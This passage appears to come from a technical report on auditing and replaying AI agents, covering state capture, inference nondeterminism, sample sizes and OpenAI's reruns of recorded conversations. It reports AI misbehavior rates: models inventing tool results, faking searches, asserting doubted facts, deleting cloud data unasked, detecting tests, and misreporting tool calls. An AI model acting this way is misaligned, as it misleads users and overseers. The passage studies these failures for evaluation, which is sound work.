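If the retailer keeps its scaffold in git, each saved version has a commit identifier. Git computes the identifier from the code and its history, so changing one character produces a different identifier. If the retailer logs the identifier with every session, the auditor can retrieve the exact code later. This fails if a developer ran the agent with uncommitted edits.

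Scaffolds change quickly. Inspect's changelog lists eleven versions between 6 and 31 October 2026, and most of the changes have a commit identifier. One change preserves the order of text and images in some prompts, and the developers warned that scores may shift when testers rerun old evaluations. Another fixed a fault that made Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat tool calls after it already had the result, which a tester could have mistaken for a weakness in the model.

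The scaffold also depends on third-party libraries, and like the packages in a sandbox, these may be newer in a later installation. Inspect 0.3.283 fixed a failure with version 2.0 of Anthropic's Python library. If someone installed the previous version of Inspect today without pinning the library versions, calls to Claude could fail. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version of every library, usually with a hash of each.

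A container image goes further and stores the operating-system files, libraries and code together. As with some model names, a developer can move an image's name to a new version, so the retailer should record the image's digest, a hash of its contents. Keeping the image is safer than keeping the instructions for building it, which usually download files from addresses that may change. Meridian Labs (2026) maintains a package for running coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI inside Inspect. In April 2026, it had to update the package's download address for Claude Code. That month it also changed how the package reconnects to Claude Code sessions, because the previous method sometimes lost part of the conversation.

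Saved code may not run later. The AI search company Perplexity moved its Sonar models to a different API, and Inspect's requests to them failed until version 0.3.283 fixed the problem. A tester who needs an earlier version has to patch it to reach those models, and should record the patch with the results.

Tools that other companies host are harder to track. The retailer could save the list of tools and descriptions that the scaffold receives at the start of each session, and compare it with the previous day's. This would reveal new tools and reworded descriptions, but not changes in how a tool works. Sending the same few test requests every day and saving the answers would catch some of those changes.

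The table lists what a company can use to save each part of a running agent and what it would still miss.

| Kind of state | What captures it | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and the agent's variables | Inspect checkpoints | Variables the code does not register, and anything after the last checkpoint |
| Notes | Inspect, if they are in a saved directory; version histories like those in Managed Agents | Notes that another service stores without keeping old versions |
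| Files in the sandbox | Inspect, DeltaBox, Planarian, E2B | With Inspect, caches and directories nobody listed; with DeltaBox, files outside the repository |
| Running processes | DeltaBox, Planarian, E2B | The far end of network connections; with DeltaBox, the kernel |
| Remote databases | Planarian's undo steps, or a branch of the database | Changes that other users make or that bypass the proxy |
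| Payments, emails and other outside effects | A log of each request and response | The service's own state, which a simulation can only approximate |
| Conversation on the provider's server | A Strands snapshot of the response ID, plus a full copy of the messages | Hidden reasoning, and everything behind the ID once the provider deletes it |
| Scaffold code | A git commit identifier | Edits that nobody committed |
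| Libraries and system files | A lock file and a stored container image | The host's kernel and hardware |
| Tools hosted by other companies | Saved descriptions and daily test requests | The code behind the tool |

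## Why the same input gives different outputs: the Thinking Machines experiment

An agent restored from a complete saved state may still not repeat what it did. Wu and colleagues saw this in half of their runs from full sandbox copies, mostly because a model normally draws each token at random. Setting the temperature to zero turns off the random draws, so the model always takes the most probable token, but the same prompt can still produce different answers.

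*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces most of the variation in outputs for the same input to how many other requests the server is handling at the same moment. This is a better explanation than the one many engineers had given, which blamed the chips because their parallel calculations can finish in an unpredictable order.

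### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

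Models often run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use the example of adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 to 1. Adding them one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half the distance to the next number. But if they are added to each other first, their sum of 0.0043 is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078.

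### How a busy server changes one user's answer

Most models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. For each operation, a GPU runs a small program called a kernel. Servers group requests from different users into batches, and the batch size can change how the kernel computes a long sum. With a small batch, the kernel may split each sum among the chip's cores and then add the partial results, which is faster because it keeps every core busy. With a large batch, every core already has enough to do, so a single core can handle a whole sum. The order in which the numbers are added can therefore change with the batch size.

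Thinking Machines Lab showed this with two short tests. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU gave results identical to the last bit, so parallel calculation alone doesn't cause the variation. But multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix gave a different result when the row was processed alone than when it was one of 2,048 rows, although mathematically the other rows have no effect on it.

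The retailer's support agent might therefore answer the same complaint differently at 3 a.m. and at noon. The retailer can't see or control the batch size, so the difference looks random.

The tiny change in a token's score usually doesn't matter, because the same token remains the most probable. The answer changes only when two candidates are nearly tied for most probable. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it ran alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 changed, and all of them were among the 4.3 percent with the closest scores. The changes disappeared at some text lengths, such as 512 tokens for another version of the model, and returned at others. A company that tests its server at only one length could wrongly conclude that its answers are repeatable.

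### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with each answer 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, in the sentence about where Feynman was born, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". Both are correct, but the model then chose its next token based on text that included one or the other. The 992 answers with "Queens, New York" also diverged from one another later.

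The researchers then replaced the kernels with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, an ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 values into four pieces of 250 because the chip has room for four. The new kernel always uses pieces of 256, so it makes three of those and a last piece of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The researchers measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with one GPU generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds and the first repeatable version took 55. An improved kernel for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, cut the time to 42 seconds, 62 percent longer than the standard software took. They had not tried hard to make the repeatable version fast.

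### Repeatable answers at a lower price

The makers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the approach within the month, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. But this mode slows down every request in a batch. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), SGLang produced 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one of them needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens a second.

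LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues developed at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, gives repeatable answers only to the requests that need them. The server first generates tokens at normal speed. It then processes them again in groups of a fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the two passes agree, the user gets the tokens. If they disagree, the server keeps everything before the first mismatch, uses the second pass's token at that point and continues from there. When one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. When every request needed one, it had to redo at most 11 percent of the tokens.

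A retailer using such a server could request repeatable answers for only its conversations about large refunds, but it would have to do so in March, when the conversations take place. If an auditor turns on a repeatable mode in September, the server will give the same answer every time, but that answer may differ from the one given in March.

The slowdown from making outputs repeatable has continued to shrink. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reports that its method takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. Many fast kernels are already repeatable, so Detent holds constant only the few settings that would otherwise change with the batch.

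These modes may also cover less than their names suggest. A server usually reads a prompt many tokens at a time but writes its answer one token at a time, and the two can use different arithmetic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) had models write an answer, then fed the same text back as a prompt and compared the scores for the next token, much as an auditor checking a log would. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from vLLM, another popular serving program, matched at all 384 positions in its repeatable mode. With Google's Gemma 3 4B they matched at only 5, or at 192 with a different attention kernel. Qin and colleagues also found differences when the server split a prompt differently or reused earlier computation, which matters for agents because each new step repeats most of the previous prompt. Their own server, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons but was slower than the standard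 software.

### When the chip changes

All of this assumes the same type of chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models at temperature zero on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and the test, the output text differed on at least one GPU type for 31 to 100 percent of the problems. Software picks different kernels for different chips, and the fast circuits that multiply matrices round differently in each generation, in ways NVIDIA does not document.

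Their remedy, ReproFuse, avoids those circuits. It does the matrix calculations with 32-bit arithmetic that follows a published standard, in an order that depends only on the size of the calculation. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, all three GPUs produced identical text. In the other combination, the outputs differed on one problem in about 1,300. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method by Yuan and colleagues that also calculates in 32 bits but leaves the order of addition to the chip.

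ReproFuse does not yet make the whole model bitwise deterministic, because it does not change the attention kernel. When the H100 was compared with the other two GPUs, the models' scores were identical to the last bit at only 9.6 percent of positions, although the text almost always matched. Cooper and colleagues also tested only models that fit on one GPU. A model with a trillion parameters needs many GPUs, and the order of addition can also change when results from several chips are summed.

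Cooper and colleagues cite a finding by Yuan and colleagues that accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9 percent across 12 runtime configurations. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on two types of GPU, using two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. The 9 percent is the standard deviation of one model's scores, so its best and worst scores must have been at least 17 points apart. The test had only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, which explains part of the spread. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. With 32-bit arithmetic, its scores on the 30 problems did not vary.

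### What a provider has to save

To reproduce an answer exactly, a tester needs more than the weights and the prompt. Each entry in the table can change the result by itself.

| What to save | Why it matters | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact tokens that the model received | One different token can change all the later ones | Application builder, except for text the provider adds |
| Version and number format of the weights | Fewer digits mean larger rounding errors | Model developer or host |
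| Type and number of chips | Each type can use different kernels and rounding | Host |
| Versions of the serving software and chip libraries | An update can change the order of addition | Host |
| Batch size at each step, or the repeatable mode in use | Kernels choose the order from the batch | Host |
| How the server divided the prompt and what it reused | These choices also change the order | Host |
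| Temperature, other sampling settings and the random seed | They determine which token the server draws | Application builder, if the host accepts a seed |

A replay can also differ from the original run because the prompt contains a different date. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 inserts today's date, so runs on either side of midnight receive different text. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make up to 37.6 percent of answers differ between chips, which looked just like a hardware problem. Somebody replaying a March conversation in September should set the date back to March.

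A customer cannot control most of what the table lists. OpenAI has let developers set a seed and has returned a label that shows when its systems change, but it promised only "mostly consistent" answers (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Stochastic CHAOS*). Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026, *Identical Runs, Different Results*) fixed the agent versions and model names in their experiments, but could not record which build of a model the host was running.

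A host would not have to save other customers' requests. Gond and colleagues found that most kernels treat every request in a batch of a given size the same way, regardless of its position. A tester could therefore, in principle, fill the other places with dummy text. *BlockLock* (2026) similarly makes answers repeatable with ordinary kernels by fixing the size and shape of the batches. The host would need to log each batch's size and shape at every step, which takes a few bytes per token.

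Saved settings are of limited use once the chips are gone. If the March server ran on an older GPU with ordinary kernels, an auditor needs the same type of GPU to reproduce its exact output. Alternatively, a program called Hawkeye can imitate NVIDIA's undocumented rounding on ordinary processors. It is about ten times slower, according to Cooper and colleagues, which would be bearable for a single disputed conversation. Using standard arithmetic on the server from the beginning, as ReproFuse does, would make the move to new chips much easier, but it is too late to do that for conversations that have already taken place.

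### One changed command

Small chances add up over a long text. If each token has a chance $p$ of changing, the chance that at least one of $L$ tokens changes is

$$1 - (1-p)^L.$$

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured 62 changes in 32,640 tokens. At that rate, half of all answers would change within 365 tokens, and 85 percent within 1,000. Cooper and colleagues found one case with a single change in 381,426 tokens. Even at that rate, an agent writing 200,000 tokens in a long job would have a 41 percent chance of departing from the original.

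A small difference in an agent's wording can lead it to take different actions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same coding agent at temperature zero, both asked to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

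After the first different command, the agent has different information in each run. If a support agent looks up the order in one run and asks the customer a question in the other, its next prompt will contain a database record in the first run and the customer's reply in the second. Its later choices then differ because of that information, and the original rounding error no longer matters.

This makes test results vary a good deal. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks switched between pass and fail across two identical runs at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on 500 software tasks, and the same agent's total score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between repetitions. Temperature zero did not make the scores steadier. Bjarnason and colleagues did not try to separate rounding from other causes, such as tools that respond at different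 speeds.

### How many runs a comparison takes

Most capability tests ask how often an agent succeeds, which many runs can answer even if no two are alike. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the support agent became more likely to split a large refund between March and September. The true rates are 30 percent in March and 40 percent in September. The auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none (5 percent significance) and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (80 percent power). The number of runs needed for each state is about

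$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.6\right]}{(0.4 - 0.3)^2} \approx 353.$$

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The terms in square brackets measure how much single runs vary at each rate. Planning 360 runs per state, or 720 in all, leaves a few spare in case some crash.

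The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. Telling 30 percent from 60 percent takes about 40 runs per state, while telling 30 from 31 takes about 33,000. Rare behavior also takes many runs to observe. If the agent splits a refund once in 1,000 attempts, the auditor needs almost 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Most agents are cheap enough to run 720 times. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same programming job cost $0.08 per run with one agent and $1.86 with another, although both used the same model. At those prices, 720 runs would cost between $58 and $1,340. When they compared two combinations of agent and model using only three runs of each, the worse one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

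The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so every run has to start from a fresh copy of the agent's notes. The auditor should also use more than one kind of refund request. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the uncertainty in success rates fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off. The auditor would therefore probably learn more from five attempts at each of 72 different requests than from 360 attempts at one.

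### What exact repetition is good for

Even if 720 ordinary runs can answer the question, bitwise determinism is still the best way to check that the auditor has restored the right agent. If the restored agent reproduces the answers recorded in March and the scores behind them, bit for bit, then the weights, prompt format and software almost certainly match. The scores matter because two neighboring versions of a model, such as Cursor's checkpoints from the same afternoon, could write the same text for a long time.

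Without a repeatable server, the auditor can do a looser version of this check on answers written at temperature zero, by feeding the recorded answers back to the restored model and counting the tokens where its choice differs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite earlier measurements in which batching changed between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of choices. A much higher share, or differences at tokens where the model was confident, would suggest that somebody had restored the wrong weights or prompt.

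Exact replay also helps when people disagree about a single event. If a customer claims the agent promised a refund and the retailer suspects somebody edited the log, an exact replay can show that the recorded prompt and seed do produce that promise, while an approximate one can't settle the matter.

Exact replay also helps developers find the cause of a fault, because a fault that appears every time is easier to find than one that comes and goes. It proves less when someone changes the input on purpose. If the auditor deletes the July note and the agent no longer splits the refund, the deletion did cause the change, but deleting an unrelated note or even a comma might have tipped the same near-tie. To find out whether the advice in the note made the difference, the auditor has to repeat the comparison with many seeds and several harmless edits, and compare how often the agent splits the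 refund in each case.

### Why capability tests need matching rates instead

Each answer customers got in March was a random draw from the agent's likely answers. The answer to a new test request also can't be checked for an exact match, because the March agent never received that request and there is no recorded answer to compare it with.

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that "deterministic inference kills" what is valuable in a model. In their experiments, testing with a single fixed answer per prompt underestimated both what models could do and how often they behaved dangerously, since rare failures appeared only after many samples. This is a strong argument against judging a model by one answer, but a much weaker one against repeatable servers, which can still draw tokens at random. SGLang, for example, can generate its random numbers from a seed, so the same prompt and seed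 always give the same answer, and a new seed can give a different one. An auditor with such a server can run 360 different seeds and later repeat any run exactly.

Setting the temperature to zero can make a capability test misleading. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4 percent at zero. A restored agent should run at the temperature it used in deployment, even though zero gives more uniform answers.

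Testing an agent only once per task can also hide an ability. With a different scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once and 15.5 percent every time. The 52.9 percent is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying until something works, and the 15.5 percent for a retailer that wants every refund handled correctly.

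Moving to different hardware seems to change these rates very little. Yuan and colleagues also tested their four models with random sampling, averaging 64 attempts at each of the 30 mathematics problems. Across six combinations of batch size and number of GPUs, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.9 points, no more than chance could produce with that many attempts. These were small models answering single questions, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive for long agent runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding shifts token probabilities by similar amounts in four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. The shifts are largest when no token is close to certain, and matter even when the temperature is above zero.

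An auditor can't assume that the restored agent's rates match March's, though, and has to compare them. Showing that the restored agent is within 10 percentage points of an original rate of 30 percent, with the same 5 percent risk of error and 80 percent power, again takes about 360 runs of each agent. The original agent's runs must have taken place in March. Even then, the rates in a test can differ from what customers experienced. OpenAI addresses this gap by rerunning recorded conversations with newer models.

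The easiest way for the retailer to prepare is to have both kinds of test run on the day of release. The model's host could run 100 fixed prompts on a repeatable server and save the answers with their scores. The retailer could run 360 simulated refund requests at the normal temperature and save the success rate. In September, rerunning the 100 prompts would show within minutes whether the host had loaded the right model. If the old chips were no longer available and the outputs no longer matched bit for bit, the auditor could still use the 360 results from March.

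## OpenAI's reruns of recorded conversations with newer models

The auditor's 360 simulated refund requests would measure how often the support agent splits a refund in a test, but real customers ramble, change their minds and bring up old complaints. OpenAI gets closer to real use by testing new models on conversations people have had with ChatGPT. It deletes the old model's reply, has a new model write another, and counts how often the new model misbehaves.

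OpenAI built the method to forecast a model's behavior before release. It is also relevant to reassessing a model after release, because OpenAI reran one model on its own recorded conversations and compared the results with the model's original behavior.

### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and have the new model write the next reply. Copies of GPT-5 Thinking, with a separate prompt for each kind of misbehavior, then check the replies for 20 problems, such as disallowed sexual content or false claims about using a tool. The share of replies with a given problem is the forecast of how often that problem will occur after release. An automated audit also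 looks for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.

After release, the same graders assess the new model's real replies to show how far off the forecast was. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of them come from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The forecasts also got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got it right in 7 of them.

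Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation came closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but did no better on the overall score they had chosen in advance. It did better where rates had changed substantially, coming closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The GPT-5.4 predictions were not strictly forecasts, because the researchers improved their software and filed new predictions after the model's release, though before they looked at the real rates.

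The table gives five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting facts as true despite doubting them | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
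| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as though it had searched for something. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have caught it before that model's release. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, the largest error in that study. Misstated tool results also tripled, but the forecast for them was almost exact.

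### Rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own conversations

A forecast like this can fail because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the researchers ran the model in a different environment from the one customers had. An auditor with a restored agent faces the same two problems and cannot tell from a wrong result alone which one caused it.

Williams and colleagues separated them with a control. Let $r(X)$ be the real rate of some misbehavior in model $X$, and let $s(X, Y)$ be the rate when $X$ answers conversations recorded from model $Y$. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is $s(5.4, 5.2)$. Its error splits into two factors:

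$$\frac{s(5.4,\,5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{s(5.4,\,5.2)}{s(5.4,\,5.4)} \times \frac{s(5.4,\,5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

In the last fraction, GPT-5.4 answers conversations that customers had with GPT-5.4. The model and the traffic match, so apart from chance, any gap between the rerun and the real replies comes from the environment. In the other fraction on the right, both runs use the same model and environment, and only the conversations differ. The control tests whether the rates match, since a model would rarely produce identical text even on identical servers. A restored agent needs this same distributional fidelity.

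The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the error from the environment and the error from other sources multiply to 21, so the environment alone must have made that forecast at least eight times too low.

Errors from these factors can also cancel out. If changed traffic makes a forecast three times too high and the environment makes it three times too low, the forecast looks perfect. An auditor who checks only the final number could trust a bad test setup.

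Williams and colleagues suspect that some rates were badly wrong mainly because they had generated the new replies with software other than what serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. OpenAI made these errors even though it had the weights, the conversations and the people who built the system, and was trying to reproduce a model that was weeks old at most. A retailer's auditor, working six months later with a simulated payment system, would probably do worse.

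OpenAI repeated the control on GPT-5.5 and published the result in July 2026 in its safety report on GPT-5.6. The median error from the environment alone was again a factor of 1.5. Some of the errors were small enough to be due to chance, but several were not. Chance has a large effect on counts of rare behavior. A problem that occurs twice in 100,000 replies would occur about four times in 200,000 on average, but could easily occur two or six times.

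An error of that size would hide the change the auditor wants to measure. In the refund example, the rate was 30 percent in March and 40 percent in September, a factor of 1.33. OpenAI measured its errors on behavior that occurs in well under 1 percent of replies. The errors may be smaller for common behavior, but nobody has shown this for support agents.

OpenAI now addresses simulation errors by running both models in the same simulation and comparing the two simulated rates. If the simulation halves both rates, their ratio is still right. The auditor could likewise run the March and September agents against the same simulated payment system and make no claim about the true rate of either. This fails if a flaw in the simulation affects only one agent. For example, if the simulated payment system rejects small credits and only the September agent tries to issue them, the test will hide the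 difference the auditor is looking for.

The retailer could also copy the control. It would feed the agent its own recorded conversations from March, cut off before each reply, and compare how often the agent splits refunds with how often it did so in the log. But this needs the March model, which Anthropic retired in August, so the retailer would have had to run the control before then to learn how far to trust its simulated payment system.

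### Changes within one model's lifetime

OpenAI could not fully check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. It had forecast the model's misbehavior rates in the model's April 2026 safety report, but by July it had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. The retailer, like anyone who keeps old test results, would have the same problem if it improved its simulated customers or its grading prompt in June. It would have to keep the March test as well as the March agent, or rerun the old agent with the new test while it still could.

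Williams and colleagues found that the rate for the median category varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Part of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt during the deployment, which would make GPT-5.2 in December a slightly different product from GPT-5.2 in January. They concluded that they should probably sample only the most recent conversations. An auditor interested in one week in March should instead sample only conversations from that week.

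Removing personal details can also change the results. In the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI found more replies that seemed to contain invented facts, and suspected that removing identifying details was causing false alarms. A company that strips names from its logs to protect customers should test whether the agent behaves the same way on the stripped text, ideally before deleting the original.

### Rerunning 120,000 coding sessions

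A newer model can often regenerate a chat reply from the conversation alone. Rerunning a coding agent's session is harder, because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact other services, and each result depends on things outside the conversation. Testers also can't simply run an unreleased model on the real systems, because it might leak data or damage something, and the test is meant to find out whether it would.

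Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools by writing the response whenever the agent asked to read a file or query a server. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent, all from sessions for which OpenAI still had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had handled the original sessions. GPT-5.5 reran the final turn of each, with GPT-5.4 simulating the tools.

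To measure realism, OpenAI gave a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared beginning of a session and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending only 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no aids. When the simulator had four aids, the judge picked it 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and their benefits added up.

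| What the tool simulator received | How it used it | What a company must have saved |
|---|---|---|
| The original session | Gave identical calls the recorded result and similar calls a plausible variation; repeated failures such as a service outage | Every tool call and its result, including errors |
| The code as it stood at the time, in a container | Ran commands that need no network and returned their real output | The commit identifier and any files nobody had committed |
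| A database of tool calls and results from other sessions | Imitated what each tool's answers usually look like | Tool logs from many sessions |
| Read-only access to network services | Looked up what a call would probably have returned | Nothing, if the services have not changed since |

The 49.5 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, partly because the researchers improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, which gave the simulator practice against this kind of judge. In the GPT-5.6 report, where GPT-5.6 Sol both reran the sessions and judged them, the simulated ending won 42 percent of the time. A newer model may be better at spotting simulated endings. A convincing result can also be wrong, because a simulated order database could return a normal-looking order with the wrong refund limit, and no judge that sees only the transcript would notice.

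The same-model control is stronger evidence. When GPT-5.4 reran its own coding sessions with the tool simulator, its rates of misbehavior were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of those in the original sessions. The control is weak evidence about serious misbehavior, which is rare. OpenAI put the rate of its second-highest severity level, which includes deleting cloud data without asking, at 0.01 percent for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, 120,000 sessions would contain about 12 cases, too few to detect an error of a third in either direction.

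The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take actions of that severity more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI later saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' sessions. In a later OpenAI simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Which records are worth saving

The researchers could use only sessions with a known code state. Reusing a coding agent's sessions in later tests therefore requires keeping the commit identifier and a copy of any uncommitted files.

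The support agent has no code repository, so its tool results matter most. They are the only remaining record of the order database as the agent found it in March. Read-only access to the live database helps OpenAI, which reruns sessions soon after they happen, but a rerun in September would get September's orders.

Errors are also worth keeping, though companies often drop them from logs to save space. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. An agent that splits a refund after the payment system rejects it twice may never do so in a simulation where every payment succeeds. A commenter on a copy of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* posted on a forum added that errors and unexpected file changes also prompt models to reason about whether they are in a test, which may explain why reruns without a tool simulator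 showed less of this reasoning than real use did.

Something other than the agent should keep the log. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent that reported searching in the Montreal region when its tool call had gone to Ashburn. Vispute and Kadam put a small program between the agent and its tools to record each request and response in a folder the agent can't change. Another program then scores how well the agent's own account agrees with this record. An auditor should replay the intercepted record.

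Such a log is small. Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, estimate that their record of a ten-step investigation takes 25 to 130 KB, compared with about 560 KB for checkpoints that each repeat everything before them. They call this a rough estimate, but the gap should grow with longer jobs. If each of $n$ steps adds $c$ bytes, a log takes $nc$ bytes and a full series of checkpoints takes

$$c + 2c + \dots + nc = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,c,$$

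which is 5.5 times as much for ten steps and about 150 times as much for 300. At 13 KB per step, the upper end of their estimate, 120,000 sessions of 300 steps each would need about 468 GB of logs. At the two cents per gigabyte per month assumed earlier, that costs about $9 a month.

### Feeding old tool results to a new model

Vispute and Kadam offer three ways to replay a saved investigation. "Narrate" walks a reader through the record without running anything. "Live" reruns the original plan on today's systems. "Mock" gives a new model, or the same model with a new prompt, the recorded tool results and compares its reasoning with that of the original run.

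One example is an agent that investigates computer faults. It received a ticket about lost database connections, found the network names in order, then checked three machines and found that the third was not accepting connections. It dropped its first plan, looked at that machine's logs and concluded that the machine had run out of memory. In a mock replay, the new model gets the same results from these checks in the same order. A report then shows whether it drew the same conclusions at each step and reached the same diagnosis.

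Replaying a recorded conversation requires only model calls, with no simulator or access to a live system. Because the tool results stay fixed, any consistent difference between runs comes from the model or its prompt. Vispute and Kadam plan to test replay on 50 recorded incidents but have not reported results, so the evidence for how it works in practice comes from OpenAI.

Mock replay tests only part of the new model's ability, because the old model has already chosen what to look at. In the database case, the hard part may have been thinking to check all three machines. A new model that would not have thought of this still gets the results of those checks, so it can look as capable as one that would have.

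### Where the recording runs out

The tester can instead let the new model choose its own tool calls and answer each one from the recording, until the model makes a call that the original run never made. If the recording holds an answer for each call with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of getting through $n$ calls without a missing answer is $q^n$. That is about 36 percent for 20 calls with $q = 0.95$, and about 5 percent for 300 calls with $q = 0.99$. Real calls are not independent, since a model that has left the original path usually stays off it, but in long jobs a missing answer is still close to certain.

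A replay can also go wrong when the recording includes the lookup that the new model makes. Suppose the March agent looked up an order, refunded $300 in one payment and looked up the order again. The recording contains one page showing $300 still to refund and another showing nothing left. If the new agent refunds $100 first and then looks up the order, neither page is right. Once the new agent changes anything, the recorded answers to its later lookups may be wrong.

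The tester needs a rule for these cases, and every rule has a cost:

- Stopping the run is honest, but it cuts off the models that behave most differently from the old one, including the more capable ones.
- Returning an error is easy, but it can push the model into behavior it would not otherwise show.
- Returning the closest recorded answer keeps the run going with facts that may be false.
- Letting a simulator write an answer handles any request, but the tester is then partly testing the agent against invented facts.

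OpenAI's simulator returns the recorded result when the new model makes the same tool call, runs the command in the saved code when it can, and invents the rest from examples. Williams and colleagues note that the recorded session helps less once the new model takes a very different path. A retailer copying this setup could label each tool result as recorded, computed or invented, because a split refund that follows five invented results is weaker evidence than one that follows five recorded ones.

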